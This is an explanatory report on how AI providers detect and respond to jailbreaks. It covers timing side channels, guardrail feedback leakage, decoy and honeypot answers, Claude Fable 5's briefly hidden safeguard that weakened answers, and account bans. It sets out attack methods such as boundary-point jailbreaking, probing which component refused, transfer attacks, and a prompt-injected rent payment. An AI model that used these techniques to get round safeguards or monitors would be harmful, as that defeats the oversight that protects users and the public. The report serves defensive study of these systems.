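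Response time can reveal things that the wording of a reply hides. A classifier that checks the question can stop a request before the model has written anything, while one that checks the answer has to wait for some text. Refusals also tend to be shorter than answers, so they finish sooner. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) tested whether a stranger using the same server could tell from timing that a model had refused someone else's request. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, the method scored 0.955 with a very small Qwen model. With a larger one it scored 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs and failed in the third. It was unreliable on Llama-3.1-8B and useless on Mistral-7B, which answered forbidden prompts at full length, so there were no short refusals to detect. This attack threatens other users' privacy. Jailbreakers can read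 their own refusals, so timing is useful to them mainly as a clue to which safeguard acted. Honest users don't need that clue, but hiding it means making some replies slower.

An account warning usually follows several flags, which makes it the closest equivalent to a delayed ban. The jailbreaker learns that the provider has noticed something, but not necessarily which prompts it noticed. An innocent user needs to know which prompts caused the warning. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a paying customer complained that the email didn't identify the activity that triggered it, and asked OpenAI which request and policy were involved. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the customer was innocent, but a wrongly accused programmer would have the same complaint and no way to answer the charge.

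After an account sends many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may temporarily run the additional checks on everything the account sends to its stronger models, including harmless questions. During that period, a delay doesn't show a jailbreaker that the current prompt looked dangerous, whether or not OpenAI intends this effect. VAC's variable wait confuses cheat makers in a similar way. The checks also slow ordinary requests from security researchers and biologists.

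### How much an explanation adds

Attackers who are blocked without explanation still learn whether each prompt got through. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports that a signal showing only whether a classifier had flagged a prompt was enough to build universal jailbreaks, in one case with about 660,000 queries on accounts exempt from bans. The exemption matters because the institute expects that repeated flags would get a standard account banned. It recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across many exchanges.

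Even if a yes or no is enough for a patient attacker, an explanation could make the work faster. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a user's bank account. A guardrail approved or rejected each action, and the attacker could read every message the guardrail sent.

In their example, a tenant asks an agent to adjust a rent payment according to a notice from the landlord, but an attacker has added an instruction to the notice to pay the rent into a different account. If the guardrail rejects the payment without giving a reason, the agent gives up on the rent increase as well. If the guardrail explains that a new payee must appear in at least two transaction records, the agent looks for a second record and the attacker forges one. A better message is that the tenant's request covers the amount of the payment and not the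 recipient. The agent can then pay the new rent to the old account, and the message gives the attacker no condition to fake.

In tests with one agent and one guardrail model, attacks succeeded in 30.3% of scenarios when the guardrail sent a fixed message and 39.3% when it wrote explanations under rules meant to stop it revealing too much. The explanations did little for honest users, since the agent completed 60.1% of their tasks under attack, compared with 58.6% with the fixed message. Man and colleagues then had the guardrail repeatedly revise its written instructions against an attacker that learned from its messages. This lowered attack success to 31.1% and raised task completion to 68.4%. They trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

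The downside of withholding feedback was clearer in a second test with a stronger guardrail model. When the guardrail had rejected at least one action, the agent finished the legitimate task in 58.1% of attempts with a fixed rejection message and in 79.2% with the guardrail's trained messages. Attack success was about 22% with either kind of message.

This is encouraging for agents, but it applies only partly to jailbreaks. The good message in the rent example depends on a protected copy of the tenant's request, which the guardrail can safely quote. When the user is the attacker, there is no honest request to quote. A provider could still tell the user which harmless part of a mixed request it will help with, but a persistent jailbreaker would learn something about the boundary from that too.

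### Making all refusals look alike

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group FAR.AI and others, reports an attack success rate of 71% when the attacker could tell which safeguard had blocked a request, and 33% when the researchers prepared the attacks without using the target. The two attacks also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the value of that one signal. The researchers built the target from small open-weight models and set it to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most uses and favourable to the defender. They also found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking each system's parts separately.

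McKenzie and colleagues recommend making refusals look similar whether a classifier or the model produced them. When a classifier flags a request, the provider could prompt the model to write the refusal, so the user doesn't see a stock phrase. To remove timing differences, the provider could run every request through all the stages, even after one has flagged it.

The extra computing should normally be affordable. If a provider blocks one request in 1,000 and each costs as much to process as any other, finishing them all adds at most about 0.1% to its computing bill. An attacker who sends hundreds of thousands of blocked prompts would raise that share, but such traffic is also easier to notice. Streaming is the bigger problem. Most chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it, so if a classifier interrupts halfway, the attacker can see that the question got through. To hide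 this, a provider would have to hold back each answer until the check had finished, which would make every honest user wait longer.

Providers have only partly followed this advice. When McKenzie and colleagues wrote, the programming interface (API) for Claude Opus 4 showed which component had blocked a request, and an attacker could infer it for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* still lists three formats, so a developer can immediately tell a classifier's refusal from the model's. A classifier's refusal has its own code, a request that fails validation returns an error, and a refusal by the model is ordinary text.

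A refusal from Anthropic's classifiers can also show which subject triggered it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the categories as cybersecurity, biology, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for other harms. Some refusals fit none of them. The reply normally includes a short explanation. This information tells an attacker a lot, but a developer needs it to decide what to do next. The developer can send requests in some categories to a less capable Claude model, but needs to reword a request for the model's reasoning. Anthropic warns that harmless security work, biology and machine learning can trigger these classifiers.

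The company has instead made probing more expensive. To disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, it charges for requests in biology, competing AI development and reasoning extraction that its classifiers refuse before the model produces any output. It chose those three areas because it measures few false positives in them. Jailbreakers pay nothing for a cybersecurity request refused before the model starts to answer, though the request still counts against the account's rate limits.

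Some of Anthropic's other changes do reveal less. The system described in its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026) replaces separate checks on the question and the answer with one that reads both together, which leaves an attacker fewer parts to tell apart. A lightweight first check screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, so the user never learns about a flag that the stronger classifier overrules. Anthropic made these changes to improve accuracy and save computing, and presents the hidden flags as a convenience for users. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, 87% fewer than its predecessor.

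A first check can pass suspicious prompts to a stronger classifier, which decides while the provider can still stop the answer. The provider can therefore keep the first alarm silent without having to let harmful answers through. The first check can be very sensitive, since its mistakes only use extra computing time. An attacker sees the final decision but not how many alarms a prompt set off. The only other clue would be a noticeable delay when the stronger classifier runs.

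OpenAI's API for its cybersecurity models relies more on accumulated activity. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily withdraw access when suspicious traffic passes certain thresholds. It can also reject individual requests from organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but a provider that keeps no record of a conversation has more reason to intervene at once, because it will have little to act on later.

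### Anthropic's invisible safeguard

Anthropic briefly tried hiding a safeguard instead. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, had visible safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and an invisible one for requests about developing frontier language models. The original system card, the safety document published with the model, said that users would not see this safeguard and that the model would become less effective at such requests instead of handing them to another model, as quoted by the AI blogger Willison (2026).

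AI researchers objected because they couldn't tell whether a poor answer came from the model's limits or from a restriction. Anthropic reversed the policy within days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change on June 11.

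The company gave the same reasons for hiding the safeguard that game operators give for hiding their checks. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," it wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It added that an invisible safeguard could be narrower, with very few false positives, and quicker to release. If attackers can find the edge of what a classifier catches, the provider has to set that edge some way outside the harmful requests, so the classifier also catches harmless requests near it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

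So honest users may have lost some answers when the safeguard was made visible. They still preferred to know about it, and Anthropic called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff". Professionals who build on an AI's answers need to trust that those answers haven't been deliberately made worse. A Call of Duty player who runs into an invisible enemy loses a match, but an engineer who unknowingly receives degraded training code may lose weeks and blame the wrong cause.

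OpenAI has moved in the same direction. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its forum, quotes a plan to notify Codex users when cybersecurity checks reroute them to another model. OpenAI also promises, on its help page for GPT-5.6, that the Codex button offering a faster model will not switch models silently.

### Attacks prepared on other models

Withholding feedback only matters if the attacker needs it from the provider. Language models learn from much of the same text and through similar training, so they tend to have some of the same weaknesses. An attacker can develop a jailbreak against an open-weight model with no limit on attempts and see far more than a yes or no, such as the score a classifier gives each version. They then need to try it on the commercial system only to find out whether it works there.

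The 33% result in the FAR.AI study came from an attack of this kind. McKenzie and colleagues noted that monitoring would be less likely to catch it, because it needed only a few dozen queries to the target instead of a long run of failures. The experiment wasn't completely blind, since they tested the prepared attacks on the target's separate parts to choose the best ones. They expect this version to fail against a classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it.

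As long as the real classifier stays on the provider's servers, the attacker has to practise on a substitute, and the provider can defend itself by making that substitute a poor match. McKenzie and colleagues advise providers not to release their safeguard models or closely related models, and not to offer them as a separate moderation service that anyone can query. Training the classifier on private data, or building it from a model no one else has, should also help.

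If the best-resourced providers follow this advice and keep their better classifiers private, smaller companies' products will be easier to jailbreak. Many small companies can't afford to train a classifier and depend on the ones that larger companies publish. The open-weight safeguard models in the FAR.AI tests all failed against simple, existing attacks.

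## Answering detected jailbreaks with harmless or false content

After detecting a jailbreak, a provider has four options, and only a false answer both withholds the harmful content and hides the detection. It should work best against automated attacks, in which one AI model writes prompts and another scores the replies. The program uses the scores to improve its next prompts and stops when a reply scores high enough. If the provider can send a harmless reply that also scores high, the program stops early and wrongly reports success.

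### How ProAct writes a decoy

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a defence called ProAct on this idea in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*. They had first tested an attack program against an ordinary filter that refuses harmful requests. Of the attacks that eventually got through, 12% did so on the first attempt and 80% had done so by the fourth, after the program had used the refusals to improve its prompts.

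ProAct starts when the protected model refuses a request. A second model confirms that the reply is a refusal and describes the harmful topic in at most five words. A third model, the defender, sees only that description and writes a decoy answer. Without the full request, the defender is less likely to answer it by accident. A fourth model, standing in for the attacker's judge, checks whether the decoy looks like a detailed harmful answer. If it doesn't, the defender gets the fourth model's reasons and tries again. ProAct sends the first decoy that passes, or the last one if it runs out of attempts.

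Many of the decoys are coded text. One example opens with "Sure", promises detailed instructions, and then gives a string of emoji codes that contains no instructions, along with the address of a website that supposedly decodes it. Others use Morse code or Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits.

Zhao and colleagues also give the goal as a formula. The attacker's judge gives a reply a score S_j, which is 1 if the reply looks harmful and 0 if it doesn't. S_g is the score a perfect judge would give. For attack prompts p, the system T should make the average of this product as large as possible:

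S_j(T(p)) × (1 − S_g(T(p)))

The product is 1 only when the attacker's judge labels the reply a success and the reply is harmless. A real jailbreak scores 0, and so does a plain refusal, even though the refusal is harmless. The formula counts only attack prompts, so a system could score perfectly while sending decoys to innocent users.

Decoy answers can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attack program makes up to ten attempts, and a filter has a 90% chance of catching each one. If the provider blocks the attempts it catches, the program has a 65% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the provider instead answers them with decoys that the program accepts as successes, the program stops after its first attempt and has only a 10% chance of success.

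### What the ProAct tests measured

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models with four attack programs, using harmful requests from four benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against two of the models on one benchmark, HarmBench.

| Attack program | GPT-OSS-20B alone | With ProAct | Qwen2.5-32B alone | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 58 | 1 | 46 | 4 |
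| TAP | 78 | 0 | 67 | 12 |
| DAGR | 91 | 2 | 85 | 38 |
| X-Teaming | 100 | 9 | 99 | 64 |

X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a whole conversation, was the hardest to stop. On another benchmark, AIR-Bench, it still succeeded 80% of the time against Qwen2.5-32B, probably because ProAct acts only when the model refuses and so cannot stop the model from answering a harmful request. A separate filter on the model's answers helped greatly against X-Teaming. With GPT-4.1-mini, the filter alone let through 8% to 26% of X-Teaming attacks, depending on the benchmark, and the filter with ProAct let through 0% to 2%. DAGR still succeeded 30% to 41% of the time against the same combination.

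The main AIR-Bench tests used a sample of 100 requests to limit costs. X-Teaming's success rate against GPT-OSS-20B fell from 89% to 11% on that sample, but only from 89% to 30% on the full list of 3,817 requests.

The scoring is a weakness. Zhao and colleagues say they took success rates from the attack programs' own reports. But a program that accepts a decoy reports a success, so they must have counted those cases as failed attacks. They say that on AIR-Bench, an average of 69% of successful defences came from a judge accepting a decoy. They don't describe a separate judge to serve as S_g, so some of the remaining successful attacks may have produced harmless replies. Nobody appears to have checked that every decoy was harmless.

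The attack programs' reports can be badly wrong. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) tested three such programs against models protected by an ordinary blocking filter. The programs reported 84 successes, but 43 of them were false.

In the ProAct tests, the small model GPT-4.1-mini also acted as attacker and judge, and by default it ran ProAct's own components. The stand-in judge was therefore the same model as the judge it imitated, with different instructions. A judge running on GPT-5 rated 100 decoys 4.52 out of 5 for compliance, compared with 4.80 from GPT-4.1-mini, so decoys can fool a stronger model that reads them once. But an attacker could also let the judge run code, and a single line would decode a Base64 decoy.

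Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct does not make a model worse for ordinary users. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B scored the same with and without it on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. But IFEval's prompts give a model almost no reason to refuse, so ProAct would hardly ever have acted. It could harm users whose innocent requests the model wrongly refuses. A nurse who asks about fatal doses of a painkiller might get a string of emoji and a claim that it contains instructions.

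Decoys could go to more harmless requests than jailbreaks. Suppose a provider receives ten million requests a day, one in 10,000 is a jailbreak, and a classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 0.05% of harmless requests, the rate Anthropic reported for its January 2026 classifiers. Each day, the provider would send decoys in response to 900 jailbreaks and about 5,000 harmless requests.

### Attackers who expect decoys

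Soosahabi and Namsani's system makes decoys by shuffling the words of the request and having a model expand the jumble into about 200 words of harmless prose. It then adds an enthusiastic opening and a follow-up question at the end. They tested it on two models with three attack programs, each pursuing 50 harmful goals. A filter either blocked the harmful answers it detected or replaced them with decoys. Two AI models reviewed the reported successes that were not decoys, and a person settled their disagreements. Genuine jailbreaks occurred in 41 of the 300 runs with blocking and in one of the 300 with decoys.

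They then adapted one of the programs, PAIR, to the defence. They warned its judge that the target might return cooperative but useless answers, and had PAIR confirm each success by sending the prompt three times. The judge still accepted 35 decoys in 50 runs. PAIR also found two genuine jailbreaks, compared with none before it was adapted and five when the filter blocked prompts instead of returning decoys. With so few runs, the difference between two and five could be due to chance.

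The same paper gives an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success per round of attack, however many prompts the attacker sends:

1 − (1 + m(1 − b) / (g(1 − m)))^−K

Here m is the share of harmful answers the defence misses, g is the chance that the attacker's judge accepts a decoy, b is the chance that it rejects a genuine jailbreak, and K is the number of promising answers the attacker can properly check in each round. With blocking, g is 0 and the limit is 100%, because a patient attacker eventually gets through. The table gives the limit when m is 5% and the attacker uses a panel of six AI judges with either a lenient or a strict voting rule.

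| Panel | Decoys accepted (g) | Genuine jailbreaks rejected (b) | Limit with one check | Limit with five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 71% | 3% | 7% | 29% |
| Strict | 8% | 18% | 35% | 88% |

A careful attacker can therefore undo most of the decoys' benefit by using stricter judges and checking five answers in each round. Checking takes time and may take expertise, so the decoys still make the attack harder. Soosahabi and Namsani say the analysis doesn't apply where the attacker can easily verify every attempt.

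The decoys can also be dangerous. When Soosahabi and Namsani told a model with its refusals removed to write persuasive but misleading answers, it sometimes wrote harmful ones. Their method and ProAct's both reduce this risk by not asking the model writing the decoy to answer the actual request.

### Keeping a suspect in conversation

A defender can also spread the deception over several turns. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses four AI agents for this. One stalls with vague replies, and another writes false leads that make the attacker feel close to a breakthrough. A third records the attacker's tactics, and the fourth coordinates the others and decides how strongly to respond.

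Li and colleagues tested HoneyTrap on 100 conversations that begin innocently and turn harmful over three to ten turns. The average attack success rate was between 6% and 14% on four models, all old by late 2026, compared with 11% to 26% for the best competing defence on each. They also report that HoneyTrap misled attackers 53% to 67% of the time, based on AI judges who rated each reply for harm from 1 to 5, with 2 meaning "misleading". These ratings classify HoneyTrap's replies but don't show that a person believed them.

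One of HoneyTrap's examples shows how an innocent user could be mistaken for an attacker. A user asks whether politicians should be accountable, then whether voters should know about leaders' substance abuse, and then whether people should learn from leaders whose impairments affected major decisions. HoneyTrap rates the probability of malice at 9%, 34% and 55%. This user is working towards a defamatory article about a president, but a history student could ask all three questions. The test of ordinary use covered tasks such as writing, mathematics and coding, but not conversations like this one.

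Wu, Wang and Liao (2025), in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, add bait questions to the protected model's safe reply and check whether the user's responses reveal a harmful goal. A small model writes the questions, and is trained to make them sound relevant without giving away anything usable. A separate filter rewrites replies that contain usable instructions. On a set of jailbreak conversations, the system defended successfully 98.05% of the time, compared with 19.96% for GPT-4o's own safeguards. But the set contained no safe requests, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so a system that treated every user as an attacker would have scored 100%.

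A bait question is less deceptive than a false answer. Asking what someone plans to do with a chemical is reasonable, and an honest user can explain. The filter is more troubling because Wu and colleagues want the attacker to believe that the rewritten reply partly answers the question.

### Decoy systems for AI agents

Computer security has for decades used decoys called honeypots, which are fake systems, or fake parts of real ones, that ordinary users have no reason to touch. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reviews honeypots that use language models and concludes that their best target is an AI agent. Simple scripted bots don't need such an elaborate fake, and skilled people tend to see through it.

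Roh, Ryu and colleagues tested this in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* in November 2026. An AI model read the source code of a vulnerable web application and planned fake pages and passwords for it. Any visitor who used one of these decoys, or attacked a place where the model had predicted trouble, was sent to an isolated copy of the application for the rest of the session. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 real applications without the decoys and five with them. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had already used, broke into 20 of the 40 without decoys and none with them, though nine of its 40 runs with decoys were missing or invalid. On 20 new applications, ARTEX broke into 15 without decoys and none with them.

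The attacks often still worked, but only on the copy, as happened in 26 of ARTEX's runs against the basic version of the defence. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of its 110 valid runs against decoys, sometimes in a report that correctly called another item a decoy. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret. Roh and colleagues did not test blocking the visitors they detected, so the experiment doesn't show that decoys protect better than blocking.

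In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested a small AI agent on a web service that leaked a real access key, and the agent used the key to steal records in 20 of 20 sessions. With the leak removed, it stole nothing in 20 sessions. With a fake key in place of the real one, it again stole nothing, and the service identified and cut off the agent in 19 of 20 sessions. The fake key therefore helped detect the agent but gave no more protection against theft than removing the leak.

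In an earlier run, an agent that could reach a real leaked key ignored every decoy beside it. AgentTrap, a similar system described by Roh and colleagues, left the real weakness reachable and lowered attack success only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

AI attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an AI penetration tester correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when given clues about them, compared with 19% without the clues. People have done this for years with much simpler tools. Bridges and colleagues describe a study that found more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet using only 20 signatures of default settings. A provider that wrote all its decoy answers in the same format, with a cheerful opening and a closing question, would make them just as easy to spot.

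Ordinary users rarely touch honeypots, which gives them a big advantage over decoy answers. The link-following program that Roh and colleagues used to imitate a normal visitor never reached the copy. But this may not hold when legitimate visitors are also AI agents. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a planted key it found instead, and lost its access.

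### Topics where a decoy survives checking

A decoy answer fools someone for longer when it is harder for them to test. These estimates assume a person with the usual skills for each crime.

| Request | How the attacker could check the answer | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | Read it | Seconds |
| Code that exploits a software flaw | Run it against a test copy of the software | Minutes |
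| Synthesis of a toxic chemical | Ask a chemist or try it in a laboratory | Days or weeks |
| Growing a dangerous pathogen | Laboratory work by trained people | Weeks or months |

Decoys are nearly useless for the first two and most promising for the last two, where a truthful answer could also do the most damage. But innocent questions about toxic chemicals and pathogens often come from researchers, who may find a false answer as hard to check as an attacker would. A plausible but wrong temperature in a protocol could waste weeks of a student's work.

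Attackers can also test for false answers without a laboratory, by using the same jailbreak to ask a harmful question whose answer they already know. If the reply is wrong, they know the provider has detected the prompt. To pass this test, the provider would have to give false answers only when the attacker doesn't know the true one, and it can't tell when that is. An attacker can also ask the same question in several new conversations and compare the answers, although a provider could counter this by storing each decoy and sending it again.

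### Claude's weakened answers

Claude Fable 5's short-lived hidden safeguard is the closest a large provider has come to decoy answers, though it was meant to weaken answers about frontier AI development, not to falsify them. Anthropic said the safeguard could alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity, or switch in a lightly retrained version, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

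Critics disagreed about what was wrong with this. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, attacked the restriction itself and argued that everyone except Anthropic should be free to use the model for frontier AI work. Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Interconnects accepted Anthropic's right to use visible cybersecurity and biology filters, and asked why AI research didn't have one too. Its author could no longer trust the model for his own work on building models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the safety document, called the restriction legitimate but said hiding it was a serious mistake.

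Within 48 hours Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, as these critics wanted. Interconnects praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

According to Silicon Canals, in the first days the visible filters wrongly sent routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to a weaker model. Users complained because they could see the switch. If Anthropic had weakened those answers silently, biologists would have had little reason to complain, and the company would have lost its easiest way of learning about the errors. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 still advises against using them for professional biology research.

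Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. If the provider responded with decoys, an innocent user could get a false answer because of text on a web page. A malicious website owner could plant such text to make AI assistants mislead people who ask about the site.

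### Is it acceptable to deceive users?

The argument for decoys begins with the claim that a person trying to build a weapon has no right to a truthful answer. Like a refusal, a false answer withholds the instructions, but it also wastes the person's time. Security teams already use similar deception. Bridges and colleagues mention Cloudflare's generated web pages, which keep malicious scraping programs busy, and chatbots that waste telephone scammers' time.

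Decoys might also deter people. Jailbreakers who know that some answers are false have to doubt all of them. Soosahabi and Namsani cite earlier research in which attackers behaved more cautiously when they believed that decoys were present. A provider could get this effect by announcing that it may answer dangerous requests falsely, without saying when it does. Warning users this way would also make the practice more honest.

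But the warning would reach honest users too. A toxicologist would have to doubt every answer about poisons, with no way to tell which ones to trust. Decoy players in games largely avoid this problem because only cheaters can see them, whereas a decoy answer goes to whoever set off the classifier, who may be an honest user.

Some people also need a clear refusal. Wu and colleagues include suicide, self-harm, and health and legal advice among the harmful topics in their guardrail. A good refusal to someone asking about suicide methods offers sympathy and the number of a crisis line. A system that replied with a decoy would give that person false information, and one that asked a bait question would treat them as a suspect. Soosahabi and Namsani accept that clear refusals may sometimes be necessary for harmless users, and say they did not study how decoys affect these users.

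A convincing decoy can also injure people, because someone who mixes chemicals according to invented instructions may hurt themselves or their neighbours even if the result is not the weapon they wanted. ProAct's meaningless strings of code avoid this danger, but they are also the easiest decoys to detect. The more realistic a false recipe is, the more carefully the provider has to check that trying it can't hurt anyone.

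Decoys are easiest to defend when they are sent to an AI agent that is breaking into a computer, because they are less likely to mislead a person. The penalty should still be reversible, since legitimate agents make mistakes. Ghifiardi's service blocked an agent for only 15 minutes, while Roh and colleagues warn that their system would leave a wrongly identified visitor on the fake copy permanently.

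A provider could require several flags before sending decoys to a human user. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests at random, someone who sends 100 harmless requests a month has only about a one in 50,000 chance of collecting three flags in that month. But the errors aren't random, and a virologist may set off the same classifier every day and be among the first innocent users to receive false answers.

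## Banning accounts after the fact

AI providers usually respond to a suspicious user by blocking the dangerous request, keeping the flag, and deciding later what to do about the account, rather than by sending decoys. Many flags on one account can lead to a warning or a ban, and flags shared by several accounts can help the provider find a whole group of them.

### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles ChatGPT users who may be planning violence. Automated systems flag suspicious conversations, and trained staff read each one alongside the user's earlier behaviour, because a message that looks harmless alone can be part of a worrying pattern. They may dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or find a violation. If the violation deserves a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the person's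 other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. When it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, it tells the police.

The wait between flag and ban here is the time that review takes. Nothing in the description suggests that OpenAI tries to confuse users by delaying bans it has already decided on, as Riot and Valve do.

Anthropic can also warn users and suspend or ban their accounts. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* gives the grounds for a ban as repeated violations of its usage policy, signing up from an unsupported location, and breaches of its terms of service. Anthropic also refers some cases to outside bodies, including 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child abuse material (Anthropic, 2026). Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded image's fingerprint with those of known illegal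 images.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a fuller sequence of responses to misuse, for an imaginary developer trying to show that its safeguards keep risk low. Classifiers immediately block harmful requests and log them. The developer temporarily suspends users who keep making suspicious requests, then warns them, then bans them. If the logged requests are serious enough, a person reviews them and reports the user to the authorities.

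OpenAI has added a step short of a ban for Astra, a model it judged able to find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts it considers higher risk get a model that refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests, and monitoring that takes in more context. Some prompts that fail on these accounts would still work for an ordinary user, so a jailbreaker learns less from the failures about the ordinary limits, though a prompt that succeeds will probably work on ordinary accounts too.

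All these steps depend on linking flags to one another, as batch-level monitoring does. Within one account, the most useful pattern is the share of requests that trigger a classifier. At the 0.05% error rate Anthropic reported for harmless requests, an honest user gets ten flags in about 20,000 requests, while an attacker with half their requests flagged gets ten in about 20. The attacker can hide by mixing in harmless requests, but to keep the flagged share at 10%, they must send nine harmless requests for each flagged one.

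A provider can compare accounts, looking for prompts that differ by only a few words or for a shared payment card or device. This catches an attacker who moves to a new account before any one account has collected enough flags to stand out.

### How many accounts an attack uses up

The UK AI Security Institute's attack on Anthropic's classifiers used 660,000 queries. The other numbers here are assumed. Suppose half of those queries get flagged and the attacker sees each block immediately. If the provider bans an account after its tenth flag, each account lasts about 20 queries and the attacker needs 33,000 accounts. If the provider bans flagged accounts in weekly waves instead, and each account can send 100,000 queries a week, the attacker needs only seven.

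| When the provider bans | Queries per account | Accounts the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| After the tenth flag | 20 | 33,000 |
| Once an hour | 595 | 1,109 |
| Once a day | 14,286 | 47 |
| Once a week | 100,000 | 7 |

At $5 an account, the attacker would pay $165,000 for accounts under the ten-flag rule and $35 under the weekly wave. By comparison, the queries cost UK AISI about $330.

Delaying the ban helps this attacker because they already know from the visible block that they were detected, which a cheat maker would have to learn from the ban. Until the ban comes, they also save the cost of new accounts.

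The result reverses if the provider hides the flags too. Seven accounts, each banned or spared at the end of a week, would give the attacker seven yes-or-no answers instead of 660,000. To learn about each query separately, the attacker would have to send each one from a different account and wait for the next ban wave. But a provider that hides every flag has to answer every flagged prompt, either truthfully or with a decoy.

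A provider can hide some flags without doing this. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers already hide overruled alarms from the user, and the company could store those alarms and count them towards a review of the account. An attacker might lose an account without ever having a request blocked, and would not know which queries had counted against it. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention using the alarms this way.

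Keeping the limit secret also helps. An attacker who knows that the tenth flag brings a ban will stop each account at nine, which takes about 36,700 accounts but loses none of them. If old flags expire after a month, the attacker can then use the same accounts again. If the provider instead sets a random limit between five and 15 for each account, an attacker who wants to lose no accounts has to stop at four flags and needs 82,500 accounts.

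### What waiting can buy

Banning one account warns whoever is behind it, so an investigator who waits may find their other accounts first. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a much larger operation around a supposed Israeli think tank. The think tank's website carried copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index favorable to Russia. OpenAI then banned a cluster of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a case that began with a lead from WhatsApp and led to a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run romance, investment and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* adds that the company blocked new registrations as well as banning the accounts.

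Both cases show that linking accounts is worth the effort, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it left any account open after it had enough evidence to close it. It may not have needed to, because a provider keeps records of conversations on its own servers and can search them after a ban. A game operator, by contrast, sees much of what a cheat does only while the cheat is running. A provider that bans early does lose the chance to see what the group would have done next, such as opening another account with the same card. But a romance scammer who keeps access to ChatGPT for another two weeks can write to more victims.

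Waiting might also give a provider more examples of a new jailbreak to train its classifier on. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested how much a detector gains from such examples, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. They made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 distinct ones in archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. They drew ten for each day, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes at the time, and attached a different harmful question to almost every one. Most of the other 900 came from forums such as Reddit and Discord, and the researchers checked their labels by hand. The harmless prompts were real conversations with a public chatbot.

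They then trained a small language model to recognise jailbreaks, using a month of prompts that people had labelled. When they left the model unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose steadily from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. They retrained another version every week on all the prompts so far, using its own earlier classifications as labels. With the detectors set to flag one harmless prompt in 1,000, the unchanged version caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained version caught 99.7%, the same as a version retrained on labels from people.

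With only one week of labelled data to start from, the self-taught detector caught 97.5% of attacks, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector that never retrained, when both flagged one harmless prompt in 100. It also failed on attacks unlike those it had seen. Against two automated methods that add strange-looking text to a prompt, it caught 10% and 14% of the attacks that produced a harmful answer.

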